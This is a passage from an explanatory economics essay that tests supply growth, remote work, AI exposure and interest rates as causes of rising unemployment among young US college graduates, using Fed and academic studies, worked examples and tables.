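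Some studies combine the two approaches. Lambert and Schindler match firms whose mix of occupations makes them equally exposed to remote work and to AI, then compare those that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with those that did not. The matching removes differences between types of work, and the advertisements show which firms offered remote work. Lambert and Schindler could not run the same test for AI, because no record of firms' AI use yet matches the scale and coverage of their data on remote work.

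## Has the supply of graduates outgrown demand?

Remote work, high interest rates and generative AI all came too late to have started young graduates' decline relative to other workers, but the number of graduates had been growing for decades. If employers' demand for them grew more slowly, graduates would fall behind other workers gradually, without any single shock. Economists' standard model of this question describes pay and has to be extended to explain unemployment.

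### A model of relative pay

The usual version comes from Katz and Murphy's *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (1992). It divides the workforce into college labor and high-school labor and relates the ratio of their pay to the ratio of their numbers:

change in log relative pay = (1/σ) × (change in log relative demand − change in log relative supply)

Relative supply is the amount of college labor divided by the amount of high-school labor. Relative demand measures how much technology and the mix of industries lead employers to want more graduates at the same pay. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers replace one group with the other. If σ is 1.4, employers want 1.4 percent more graduates relative to other workers when graduates' relative pay falls by 1 percent.

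Katz and Murphy estimated that each 1 percent increase in the relative supply of college graduates lowered their relative pay by 0.709 percent, which implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1/0.709, or about 1.41. If relative supply rises by 10 percent and demand stays flat, relative pay falls by about 7 percent, which would shrink a college wage premium of 75 percent to a little over 60 percent.

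Over the whole period studied, the relative supply of graduates grew by about 4.5 percent a year, yet their relative pay showed almost no downward trend, so demand must have grown about as fast. The model also explains much of the variation between decades. Supply grew fastest in the 1970s, when the graduate pay premium fell, and more slowly in the 1980s, when the premium rose sharply.

### From lower pay to unemployment

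In this model, pay adjusts until everyone has a job, so a surplus lowers graduates' pay but leaves none of them unemployed. If pay is rigid, however, a surplus can cause unemployment. Suppose an economy has 100 graduate jobs and 100 graduates, and 10 more graduates arrive. If salaries don't fall, employers have no reason to create more jobs, and 10 of the 110 graduates, or 9 percent, cannot find graduate work. Many would take other jobs and be underemployed rather than unemployed.

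A surplus of graduates could also raise unemployment by making each applicant take longer to find a job, since more people would apply for each opening. Economists often assume that hires rise about half as fast, in percentage terms, as the number of people looking. On that assumption, a modest surplus would not be enough to explain the fall that Cline and Kaymak measured in young graduates' monthly exit rate from unemployment, from 47 to 37 percent. The number of job-seekers per opening would have to rise by about 60 percent.

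Both mechanisms should hurt beginners most. Katz and Murphy discuss the economist Richard Freeman's 1975 hypothesis that changes in the labor market hit new entrants hardest because seniority rules and knowledge of the firm protect established workers. Beginners also suffer because a small slowdown in growth can remove many openings. An employer with 1,000 graduates, 30 of whom retire each year, needs to hire 50 to grow by 2 percent but only 40 to grow by 1 percent. That is a fifth fewer openings, even if nobody loses a job.

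### Demand after 2000

In the Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (March 2025), Cline and Kaymak applied the supply-and-demand model to data from 1963 to 2022. College labor grew from about 20 percent of non-college labor in the late 1960s to about 100 percent. The college wage premium rose from about 60 percent to more than 100 percent around 2000 and has since slipped to about 90 percent. They conclude that technology and other changes made graduates steadily more productive relative to other workers until about 2000, and that growth in demand has favored neither group since then.

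That conclusion depends on σ. Suppose relative supply rises by 30 percent while graduates' pay falls from 2.0 to 1.9 times that of other workers. If σ is 1.4, relative demand must have grown by about 21 percent, because otherwise graduates' relative pay would have fallen much further. If σ is 5, relative demand has hardly grown.

Cline and Kaymak set σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and non-graduates, at 5. They argue against the traditional values because a σ of 1.5 would require the relative efficiency of graduates to have risen 48-fold since 1963. If two non-graduates could do one graduate's job in the 1960s, it would take 96 today. The argument is persuasive against a low σ held constant for 60 years, but it does not show that 5 is right for the past ten. Both values imply that demand for graduates grew more slowly after 2000 than in the decades before.

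A high σ also weakens the link between a surplus of graduates and graduate unemployment. With a σ of 5, a 10 percent increase in graduates lowers their relative pay by only about 2 percent, because employers readily use them in place of other workers. A surplus would then spread through the whole labor market instead of leaving graduates without work. Cline and Kaymak project that the graduate pay premium will fall slowly, to 76 percent in 2042, if supply keeps growing at its pace since 2000 and demand growth stays neutral.

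San Francisco Fed economists Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) reached a similar view of demand by a different method in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*. They let σ change over time and estimated that it rose from about 2.5 through 1996 to about 6 afterward. A model fitted only to the earlier years overstates the 2023 premium by about 25 log points. They attribute the stagnation mainly to weaker growth in demand, which began to push the premium down around 2010, and less to rising supply.

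Their estimate of the supply effect is shaky, however. In the preferred version of the model, extra graduates raise graduates' pay after about 2005, which makes little sense, and the economists put little weight on that result. The slowdown in demand is better supported because it also appears in simpler versions of the model.

Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in 2016 that demand for cognitive work began to fall around 2000. In their account, graduates who could not get such work moved into sales and clerical jobs and pushed less educated people into manual ones. Providence Business News' *Why are so many college graduates driving taxis?*, a column on an earlier version of the argument, objected that the wage premium had held up, which would be odd if skills were losing value. But the premium is a ratio, so it can stay the same while both groups' pay falls, if graduates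 take worse jobs and the people they displace take even worse ones.

Underemployment is a more direct test, and it gives the theory little support for recent years because it fell among young graduates between 2015 and 2023. Graduates may have been taking lower-skilled jobs in the 2000s, but this did not become more common in the years when they lost their advantage over the average worker.

### How many more graduates?

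The share of the American labor force aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 31 percent in 2000 to 45 percent in January 2025 (McKay, 2025, *What happened to the college wage premium?*, Minneapolis Fed). The model uses the ratio of graduates to non-graduates, which rose from 45 per 100 in 2000 to 82 per 100 in 2025. This ratio grew about 2.4 percent a year, roughly half the rate that Katz and Murphy measured for 1963 to 1987. Their measure differs in that it counts hours and splits people with some college between the two groups, but there is no sign that supply growth has sped up.

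The number of new graduates has grown slowly too. According to official counts, colleges awarded about 1.90 million bachelor's degrees in 2014–15 and 2.02 million in 2021–22, a rise of 6 percent. Advisor Perspectives' *College Graduates Are Down But Not Out in the Job Market* (2026) notes that the share of high-school graduates who go to college has declined slightly over the past decade. The graduate share of the workforce is still rising because the people who retire are less likely to have a degree than those who replace them.

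The number of computer science degrees, by contrast, rose from about 60,000 to 108,000 over the same seven years, accounting for about 40 percent of the increase in all bachelor's degrees. Olson says, without giving dates, that the number more than doubled, which is right for the decade to 2022. Students choose a subject years before they look for work, so many who enrolled during the technology boom of 2021 finished around 2025, long after it had ended. Oxford Economics, an advisory firm quoted by Encoura, blames high unemployment among recent graduates mainly on a structural shift in technology hiring "amid strong labor supply growth".

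That could explain much of the trouble among programmers, but only about one in 19 bachelor's degrees is in computer science. A 10-point rise in these graduates' unemployment rate would add about half a point to the rate for all young graduates, which has risen 1.3 points since July 2023.

### Degree requirements in job advertisements

Bengali and colleagues also looked for a slowdown in demand in online job advertisements. When an advertisement named no minimum education, they assigned the level usual in the occupation. According to McKay, there were about 1.2 advertisements for college graduates for every one aimed at people with a high-school education in 2010, and about 0.6 by 2020.

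The halving probably overstates the fall in demand. Online advertising began with office work and later spread to shops, warehouses and restaurants, which would lower the ratio even if employers wanted as many graduates as before. Employers also raised their requirements within many occupations. In *No Longer Qualified?*, Burke, Sadighi and colleagues (2023) studied 200 million online advertisements from 2007 to 2019 and found that this rise lasted longer than economists had thought. They suggest that changing requirements can make it harder to match workers with employers in the same occupation.

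Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the recruitment site Indeed, found that the share of American job advertisements requiring at least a bachelor's degree fell from 20.4 percent in 2019 to 17.8 percent in January 2024. Requirements loosened in 41 of 47 occupational groups, including project management, where the share fell from 67.3 to 58.1 percent.

When employers drop a degree requirement, graduates can still apply, but so can people without degrees. This would slow graduates' job search and help non-graduates, which is consistent with graduates having a smaller advantage in finding jobs.

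The timing of looser degree requirements matches rising graduate unemployment better before 2024 than since. Indeed's Hiring Lab found that the share of job postings requiring a degree rose from 16.6 percent in November 2023 to 19.3 percent in November 2025. Most of that rise came from a change in the mix of jobs on offer. With the mix held at its 2019 proportions, the share was 18.5 percent in March 2024 and 18.6 percent in November 2025. Employers therefore stopped relaxing their requirements just as graduate unemployment was rising. Some may have added a degree requirement to reduce a large number of applications, in which case the requirement is a result of the weak job market.

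### Are today's graduates less selected?

As more people earn degrees, the mix of people who count as graduates can also change. Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Graduate unemployment ‘another whip’ to attack US sector* (2025), points out that many people who would once have counted as high-school graduates now count as college graduates. If they would have struggled to find work with or without a degree, graduate unemployment rises even though nobody's prospects have changed.

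In a hypothetical labor force of 100 people, the 30 with the best prospects have an unemployment rate of 3 percent, the next 10 have a rate of 5 percent, and the other 60 have a rate of 8 percent. If only the top 30 have degrees, the graduate rate is 3 percent and the non-graduate rate is 7.6 percent. If the next 10 also get degrees and the degrees do nothing for them, the graduate rate rises to 3.5 percent and the non-graduate rate to 8 percent. Both groups look worse off, but the overall rate stays at 6.2 percent.

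Research on pay gives this idea some weight, though the two studies discussed here did not measure unemployment. Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues (2025), in *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth*, modeled American wages from 1940 to 2020 and concluded that changes in the quality of workers mattered more for wage inequality than changes in the price of skills. Bleemer and Quincy (2025), in *Changes in the College Mobility Pipeline Since 1900*, examined why degrees now pay off less for students from poorer families and found that selection into college was a minor factor.

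Selection also complicates the finding that demand stopped favoring graduates. If the average graduate's skills fell relative to other workers', the pay data would look the same as if technology had stopped helping graduates. Cline and Kaymak cannot rule this out. Investment in equipment, which usually goes with demand for educated workers, grew as fast after 2000 as before, so technology may still have favored skill. They doubt that college got systematically worse, and suggest that people without degrees now pick up technical skills at school, so employers can infer less from a degree than they used to.

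Selection is too weak to explain the rise since 2019. Suppose a tenth of today's young graduates would not have got a degree under 2019 conditions, a high estimate for so short a period, and the other nine tenths still have the 2019 unemployment rate of 3.8 percent. The extra tenth would need a rate of about 19 percent to bring the average up to the latest 5.3 percent, but the rate for young people without a degree is only about 7 percent.

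This calculation does not rule out a decline in what the average graduate can do, for instance because of disrupted schooling in the pandemic, since such a decline would not depend on how many people get degrees. But the decline would have to be large, and employers would have to have noticed it quickly.

### Older graduates, pay and timing

If there were simply too many graduates, experienced ones should suffer too, because employers appear able to substitute readily between graduates of different ages. Bengali and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 8 to 13 between groups defined by age and sex. But experienced graduates' unemployment rate has barely moved, and Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) observes that the gap between young graduates and graduates of all ages seems to be widening.

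Freeman's hypothesis can explain how a surplus of graduates could exist while unemployment among older graduates stays low, since employers who have too many graduates can stop hiring before they lay anyone off. The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that job-finding rates have dropped markedly over the past three years for unemployed people of prime working age and for those with a college education. Older graduates who lose their jobs may also be struggling to find new ones, but few of them lose their jobs. Their low unemployment is therefore weaker evidence against a surplus than it first appears, though weak hiring could also have other causes.

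Pay is also a less decisive test than it looks, because the average graduate premium is still large but new graduates earn a smaller one. In *Why Do Wages Grow Faster for Educated Workers?*, Deming (2023) found a premium of 27 percent at age 25 and 60 percent at age 55, so pay for new graduates could weaken considerably without much effect on the average.

The average graduate wage premium has now started to fall. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín estimate that the log premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). Graduates' pay therefore went from about 87 percent above other workers' to 78 percent above. If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups (σ) is 1.41, the relative supply of graduates must have outgrown relative demand by about 7 percent. The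 researchers conclude that demand for graduates shrank, the first sustained fall in a series that goes back to 1914. They also link about 28 percent of the premium's decline to slower wage growth in occupations exposed to AI, but stress that this does not prove AI caused it.

The size of the recent fall in the premium is uncertain. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) notes that in April 2023 the Census Bureau changed how it records very high earnings, which can inflate the measured premium in exposed occupations from then on. An uncorrected series could therefore understate the decline. The paper also notes that the premium had stopped rising before 2022, so a study that starts in that year may treat part of an older stagnation as new.

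The supply explanation is weakest on timing. Graduating classes grew by less than 1 percent a year between 2015 and 2022. Slow supply growth with neutral demand is consistent with the long erosion before 2019, but it cannot by itself explain the sharp turn in 2023.

Since March 2024, unemployment has risen more among young people without degrees than among young graduates. This is evidence against the idea that the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 hid a surplus of graduates that had been building up for years. If the slowdown had exposed such a surplus, young graduates should have suffered more than young people without degrees.

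## Has remote work reduced the hiring of beginners?

The number of graduates grew too slowly to explain why their job prospects worsened suddenly, but remote work spread within months, mostly in the office occupations where many graduates start. It is about four times as common in the United States as before the pandemic, according to *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026), an article on the New York Fed's blog. Economists who blame remote work argue that hiring a beginner is partly an investment, worthwhile only if the beginner learns, and that people learn less when their colleagues are far away.

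### What beginners learn from colleagues nearby

The most detailed evidence on training comes from one company. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) studied software engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Colleagues there review every important piece of code before it goes live and leave written comments, so the firm has a record of everyday teaching that most offices lack. The study analyzed 174,014 comments on the work of 1,055 engineers.

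Before the pandemic, some engineering teams sat together in one building and others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers on the one-building teams received 23.9 percent more comments on each piece of code than those on the split teams. Most of that advantage disappeared within months of the offices closing in 2020. Losing proximity cut feedback by an estimated 18.3 percent, or about 1.5 comments per piece of code. Comments from people outside the team showed no such change, so it is unlikely that the one-building teams had simply been doing work that needed more review.

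Engineers under 29 lost about 2.5 comments per piece of code, while the loss for older engineers was too small to distinguish from zero. Teams whose members worked ten minutes apart exchanged no more feedback than teams spread across the country. A single distant colleague could also reduce feedback among the rest of the team, because everyone then met by video. Engineers in the same building gave each other 14.5 percent less feedback if even one teammate worked in another building.

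In 2023 the retailer began to require three days a week in the office. Engineers whose teammates were all based at headquarters then became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug than engineers on scattered teams, a large difference when only 3.5 percent of changes contained one. The difference was nearly twice as large for engineers new to the firm.

Teaching takes up senior people's time. After the offices closed, experienced engineers from teams that had shared one building completed about 0.6 more pieces of code a month, relative to those from teams split across buildings. A typical engineer completed two a month. Remote work can therefore raise a firm's output today while slowing the training of the people it will need later.

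Lambert and Schindler build these two costs, slower learning and more supervision, into a model of hiring. An experienced worker is worth a yearly surplus (output minus pay) divided by the interest rate plus the yearly rate at which such workers leave. A beginner's value also includes the chance of becoming experienced:

value of a beginner = (yearly surplus + learning rate × value of an experienced worker) / (interest rate + learning rate + leaving rate)

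A beginner's surplus is output minus pay and the cost of senior time spent on supervision. Suppose an experienced worker brings in a surplus of $20,000 a year, the interest rate is 5 percent and 15 percent of experienced workers leave each year. That worker is worth $20,000 / (0.05 + 0.15), or $100,000. Suppose also that a beginner produces $70,000 of work a year, earns $50,000 and has a 20 percent chance of leaving each year.

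| | Team in one office | Team working apart |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of supervising a beginner, per year | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Average time to become experienced | 4 years | 5 years |
| Value of a beginner to the firm | $70,000 | $56,000 |
| Beginners' share of new hires | 41% | 36% |

The last row assumes that beginners and experienced workers cost the same to recruit, so the firm hires them in proportion to their value. The beginner in this example still earns the firm a profit, but hiring shifts toward experienced workers because they have become relatively more attractive.

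### Whom the retailer hired

The retailer's hiring changed as this model predicts. More than half of its new engineers were under 29 before the offices closed, less than a third were while they were closed, and more than half were again after they reopened. When the offices were open, new engineers at headquarters were 7 to 10 years younger than those hired for remote posts or smaller offices, where almost everyone had distant teammates. The company's other office staff showed a similar pattern.

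The firm also had trouble keeping the people it had trained. During the closure, 1.2 percent of engineers from one-building teams left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9 percent of similar engineers from split teams. Other employers got part of the benefit of this training, which gives any firm a reason to hire people already trained elsewhere.

The hiring evidence is weaker than the evidence on feedback because there is no second firm to compare with. Different people may have applied during the pandemic, and remote jobs may have been more senior to begin with. One reader of the blog article also objected that the findings may not carry over to finance or consulting, because software engineering has formal code review and output that is easy to measure. That is a fair objection to applying the numbers elsewhere, but engineers already do much of their teaching in writing, on a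 screen, so distance might harm them less than people who learn by listening to a colleague on the phone.

### Where the 64 percent comes from

The researchers then used the Current Population Survey to check whether the pattern at the retailer held nationally. They count graduates under 29 as young, a slightly wider group than the New York Fed's 22-to-27-year-olds. Between 2017–19 and 2022–25, unemployment in this group rose from 3.1 to 3.7 percent, while among older graduates it fell from 1.9 to 1.8 percent. Emanuel attributes 64 percent of the increase to remote work, using a slightly shorter period that ends in 2024.

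The calculation separates occupations that can be done remotely, such as software engineering and marketing, from others, such as nursing and mechanical engineering, and then makes three subtractions. The top row of the table and the final 0.65 are published figures. The middle row was reconstructed from the researchers' other numbers.

| Change in unemployment rate, 2017–19 to 2022–24 | Under 29 | 29 and over | Young minus older |
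|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates in remotable occupations | +0.88 points | −0.11 | +0.99 |
| Graduates in other occupations | about +0.24 | about −0.10 | about +0.34 |
| Remotable minus other | | | +0.65 |

Unemployment among young graduates in remotable occupations was therefore 0.65 percentage points higher than expected from the other three groups. About 61 percent of young graduates work in such occupations, so the effect on all young graduates is 0.65 × 0.61, or 0.4 points. That is 64 percent of the 0.63-point rise in their unemployment rate.

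The result depends on the assumption that, without remote work, young graduates' job prospects would have worsened equally in both kinds of occupation. Anything else that hurt beginners in remotable jobs after 2019 would count as an effect of remote work. AI or a collapse in technology hiring could have done this. The researchers found a similar effect after controlling for AI exposure. They also found that the extra unemployment came from people who had lost jobs involuntarily and stayed out of work, rather than from people who quit or were temporarily laid off.

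The last step also assumes that the result of the comparison of occupations applies to all young graduates, though the comparison leaves out those who have never had a job. In a revised version of the paper, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais report an unemployment rate of 6.3 percent for everyone under 29 and 5.4 percent when people with no recent job are excluded. If remote work hurts complete beginners most, the 64 percent figure is too low.

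Sampling error matters more than either assumption. The 0.65-point estimate has a p-value of 0.029, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.2 points. By the same arithmetic, remote work would explain anywhere from about 6 percent of the rise to more than all of it. The survey is good evidence that young graduates in remotable occupations fared worse, but its estimate is too imprecise to show whether remote work explains two thirds of the rise or one third.

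Remote work explains less of the unemployment gap between young people with and without degrees. Only 22 percent of young non-graduates work in occupations that can be done remotely, so the shift to remote work should have hurt them less than graduates. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose by 0.78 percentage points relative to non-graduates of the same age. When Emanuel and colleagues accounted for whether jobs could be done remotely, this relative increase shrank by about a third, to 0.53 points.

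### Hires and job advertisements in four countries

Lambert and Schindler studied hiring instead of unemployment, with far more data. They used 243 million hires, reconstructed mainly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They measured the share of new hires going into junior positions and the share of advertisements asking for no more than three years' experience.

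In 2019, about two thirds of new hires were for junior positions. That share held steady before the pandemic, dipped in 2020 and 2021, and began to fall sharply in late 2022, ending 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. In the United States, monthly hiring into the lowest grade fell by 29 percent between 2017–19 and 2023–25, while hiring into senior positions rose by 5 percent.

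To look for the cause, Lambert and Schindler gave each occupation two scores. The AI score is the exposure measure from *GPTs are GPTs*, and the remote-work score is the share of the occupation's advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work. The next table, from the May 2026 version of their paper, gives the change in beginners' share, in percentage points, for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) that an occupation scores higher.

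| | Remote work, alone | AI, alone | Remote work, both entered | AI, both entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.34 | −1.42 | −0.41 |
| Junior share of hires, by firm | −1.88 | −1.59 | −1.57 | −0.45 |
| Advertisements for beginners, by state and occupation | −1.06 | −0.56 | −1.24 | +0.27 |
| Advertisements for beginners, by firm | −1.10 | −0.80 | −1.15 | +0.06 |

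The remote-work and AI-exposure scores each seem to explain a decline when used alone. When both are in the same regression, the remote-work estimates barely change, while the AI estimates shrink by more than two thirds or turn positive. This would be expected if the AI score had mostly been picking up the effect of remote work.

The data on job advertisements support that interpretation better than the data on hires do. In the firm-level comparison of advertisements, the margin of error on the AI estimate runs only from about −0.2 to +0.3 points. For hires it runs from −1.4 to +0.5, so the data cannot rule out an AI effect almost as large as the one that appeared when AI was tested alone.

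Lambert and Schindler still found the remote-work effect when they excluded computer occupations, where the technology slump might have produced it. The effect appeared for hires in each of the four countries, though in Britain AI exposure also predicted a decline in one of the two comparisons.

The September version of Lambert and Schindler also matched firms that had advertised remote jobs with firms that had not. Beginners' share of both hires and advertisements fell by 1.0 to 1.3 points more at the firms that had advertised them. Firms chose whether to offer remote work, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result makes it harder to argue that the scores merely identify office jobs.

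### Can anyone tell remote work from AI?

Remote work and AI affect many of the same occupations, and which appears to matter more depends partly on how researchers measure each one. Lambert and Schindler repeated their regression using other scores in 24 combinations, and remote work had the larger effect in 21 of them. Two of the three exceptions used the index of remotable occupations that Emanuel and colleagues rely on. That index measures whether people could do a job from home, not whether employers let them.

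Among all workers under 29, with and without degrees, unemployment rose by 0.61 percentage points more in remotable occupations than in others. When Emanuel and colleagues controlled for AI exposure, the difference fell to 0.41 points and was only marginally significant. The estimate for AI exposure was not significant. A survey of this size has trouble separating the effects of remote work and AI, but the fall of a third suggests that they account for some of the same rise in unemployment.

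Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) still finds an AI effect after adjusting for remote work, which it measures from people's own answers in the Current Population Survey. Its estimate of the AI-related loss of employment among workers under 30 did not change when it controlled for how much of an occupation's work people could do from home. Controlling for how much they actually worked from home reduced the estimate by a third to a half.

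These results conflict less than they seem to because the studies measure different things. Lambert and Schindler measure beginners' share of hiring, so their figures would not reflect a cause that reduced the hiring of beginners and experienced people equally. The other two studies measure how many young people have jobs, which also depends on how many leave and how much firms hire in total.

Remote work may also lead to AI use. Gregor Schubert, in *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), finds that firms with a larger share of remote jobs later have a larger share of jobs involving generative AI. The pattern holds when Schubert excludes technology firms, and when he uses local commuting times to isolate differences in remote work unrelated to a firm's interest in new technology. If Schubert is right, some of what looks like an effect of remote work could come from firms that adopted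 AI early because their staff already worked online. Controlling for AI exposure would not remove this problem, since exposure does not measure which firms adopted AI. Lambert and Schindler themselves do not rule out large effects of AI on employment.

### Did experienced workers take the remote jobs?

A reader of the New York Fed article proposed that remote work reduced the hiring of beginners because of applicants' preferences rather than employers'. Experienced people like working from home, so they may have competed for remote jobs and left fewer for beginners. The reader added that firms that hired young people after ordering staff back to the office might just have been replacing experienced workers who had quit.

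The researchers replied that the first idea implies that older workers moved into remotable occupations, for example from mechanical to software engineering. Such moves are difficult and rare, and the share of the labor force in remotable occupations has hardly changed. If return-to-office orders had driven many older people out of work, their employment rate would have fallen, but it has not.

This answers the objection about people who switch occupations, but not the one about people who stay in theirs. An experienced developer in Ohio can now apply for a job in Seattle without moving, so a remote opening may attract more experienced applicants than an office job would. In that case, employers would hire fewer beginners even if training them cost no more than before. Remote work would still be the cause, but better mentoring would help less.

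Lambert and Schindler found that the gap between senior and junior starting pay widened in occupations more exposed to remote work. That favors the explanation based on training costs, in which employers want experienced people more, which would raise their relative pay. If experienced people were instead crowding into remote jobs because they enjoy them, the gap should have narrowed, since many workers accept lower pay in return for working from home. Both explanations could be operating.

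### The years remote work cannot explain

The 64 percent estimate starts from the average for 2017 to 2019. Young graduates had already lost most of their old advantage by then, so the estimate does not cover that loss.

Remote work does not easily explain the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since the middle of 2023, because the share of job advertisements offering remote or hybrid work has been broadly stable since 2022 in all four countries. A permanent fall in the hiring of beginners should raise their unemployment rate to a new, stable level. This should take months rather than years, because more than a third of unemployed young graduates leave unemployment every month.

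Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms reacted late, once remote work had gone from an emergency measure to a permanent arrangement in 2022 and 2023. The hiring boom of those years could also have hidden the effect for a while, since employers short of staff hire people they would otherwise turn down. Both explanations would account for a delayed drop in the hiring of beginners, but they don't easily explain why unemployment among young graduates kept rising into 2026, unless remote work does more harm when hiring is weak.

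The effect of remote work is small enough to leave room for other causes. Construction carpenters score one standard deviation below the average for remote work, and financial analysts score one above it. By 2025, beginners' share of hires had fallen 4 to 5 percentage points more for analysts than for carpenters. If remote work had no effect on carpenters, and its effect rises linearly with the score, it reduced beginners' share in an average occupation by 2 to 2.5 points, about a quarter of the 8-to-11-point fall in the four countries. The rest of the fall was common to occupations that went remote and those that did not, so comparing them cannot identify its cause.

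## How much is due to interest rates and weak hiring?

Beginners have lost ground even in occupations that can't be done from home, so part of the cause must affect the whole job market. The obvious candidate is a general shortage of openings. American employers have been hiring less since 2022 while laying off few people, which economists call a low-hire, low-fire market. Many economists blame the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, although firms can also stop hiring for reasons unrelated to borrowing costs.

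### A job market that is hard to enter

The hires rate is the number of people employers take on in a month as a percentage of all employees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures it by surveying employers rather than households. The separations rate is the equivalent for people who quit, lose their job or leave for another reason. The table gives twelve-month averages from the Economic Policy Institute.

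| Twelve months to | Hires rate | Separations rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 3.67% | 3.53% |
| December 2019 | 3.87% | 3.75% |
| May 2022 | 4.43% | 4.03% |
| March 2024 | 3.67% | 3.53% |
| March 2025 | 3.36% | 3.31% |
| March 2026 | 3.32% | 3.28% |

The hires rate was 3.1 percent in February 2026, the lowest since January 2011 outside the pandemic. In October it was 3.4 percent, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026), and the layoff rate was 1 percent, near its historic low.

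Low layoffs protect people who have a job but don't help people looking for their first. The unemployment formula above, entry divided by entry plus exit, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the share of unemployed people who find work each month falls by a quarter for everyone, and layoffs also fall a little.

| | Entry per month | Exit per month | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
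| Established workers, before | 0.6% | 30% | 2.0% |
| Established workers, after | 0.5% | 22.5% | 2.2% |
| Young graduates, before | 1.9% | 40% | 4.5% |
| Young graduates, after | 1.9% | 30% | 6.0% |

The rate at which young graduates become unemployed stays the same because many enter unemployment straight from university, and employers cannot reduce that number by keeping their existing staff.

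Household surveys are consistent with this. The Dallas Fed found no increase in the number of young workers moving from jobs in AI-exposed occupations into unemployment, and job-finding rates fell at every level of exposure for both young and older workers. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* traces the fall in young people's employment in those occupations mainly to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, as students do when they leave university with a job offer.

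Weak hiring could explain about half of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since July 2023. Their unemployment rate was then 4.0 percent on the Institute's figures. With a monthly entry rate into unemployment of 1.9 percent, that implies that about 46 percent of unemployed graduates left unemployment each month. The hires rate has since fallen by about 15 percent. If graduates' chances of leaving unemployment had fallen in the same proportion, to about 39 percent, their unemployment rate would now be 4.7 percent. The actual rate is 5.3 percent, so weak hiring would account for 0.7 points of the 1.3-point rise. The hires rate has barely moved since mid-2025, so most of this effect should have come by then, but the graduates' rate has risen by another 0.4 points since.

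This rough estimate could be wrong in either direction. The hires rate includes people who move from one employer to another. When an analyst leaves one bank for another, the move fills one opening and creates another, so a drop in such moves lowers the hires rate without reducing the number of jobs open to people who have none. But people who change jobs usually move up, and the vacancies they leave are often ones a beginner could fill. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) cites research by John Haltiwanger, Henry Hyatt and Erika McEntarfer (2018) showing that such moves become rarer in a slowdown, especially among young workers. In October 2026 only 2.1 percent of American workers quit their jobs.

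### Which industries hire less?

The Economic Policy Institute thinks weak hiring is a major cause of young graduates' trouble because hiring slowed so widely. The hires rate fell by 0.8 percentage points overall between the year ending March 2023 and the year ending March 2026. It fell less in the industries where young graduates are more likely to work, and the most in leisure and hospitality, which employs 15.3 percent of young people without degrees but only 7.8 percent of young graduates. More than half of young graduates work in private education and health, professional and business services, or the public sector. The Institute reasons that if AI or some other structural change were reducing demand for graduates, hiring should have slowed more in those industries than elsewhere.

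Data on total employment suggest the same. Since 2023, employment has grown by 11.0 percent in private education and health and by 3.3 percent in the public sector, but has fallen by 1.8 percent in professional and business services.

But a fall in percentage points is naturally larger where turnover is high. If restaurants cut their hires rate from 8 to 6.4 percent and banks cut theirs from 3 to 2.4, both have reduced hiring by a fifth, although the restaurants' rate has fallen by 1.6 points and the banks' by 0.6. Industry figures can also miss a change that affects particular jobs. A hospital can hire more nurses and fewer junior administrators, and its hires rate would not show the shift. The employer survey does not record the age or education of the people hired, so the Institute has good evidence that hiring is weak everywhere but much less evidence that weak hiring is the only cause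 of graduates' difficulties.

### From the Federal Reserve to a first job

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised its main interest rate by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). It raised the rate seven times in 2022 and held it at 5.25 to 5.50 percent from July 2023 until September 2024, according to Finder.

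Higher interest rates make a company's future profits worth less today. Investors who could earn 2 percent a year elsewhere would pay about $82 million for a $100 million profit due in ten years, but investors who could earn 6 percent would pay only about $56 million. If the same profit were due next year, the price would fall only from $98 million to $94 million. Young technology companies expect most of their profits far in the future, so they lose the most value. They find it harder to raise money and have less reason to hire people for products that will take years to pay off.

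Hiring a graduate is also a long-term investment. In Marketplace's *The tough job market for new college grads*, the Harvard economist David Deming describes a young graduate as "like a capital investment", which firms postpone when they are not confident.

That comparison suggests that higher rates should make firms prefer experienced people, but only slightly. In the hiring example from the discussion of remote work, an experienced worker was worth $100,000 to a firm with a 5 percent interest rate, and a beginner $70,000. At 10 percent, the experienced worker is worth $80,000 and the beginner about $55,000. Both lose roughly a fifth of their value, and beginners' share of new hires falls by less than one percentage point. Expensive borrowing should therefore cut hiring at every level. Beginners would suffer more because all of them need to be hired, not because employers had turned against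 them. Higher rates would not explain much of the 8-to-11-point fall in beginners' share of hires that Lambert and Schindler measured.

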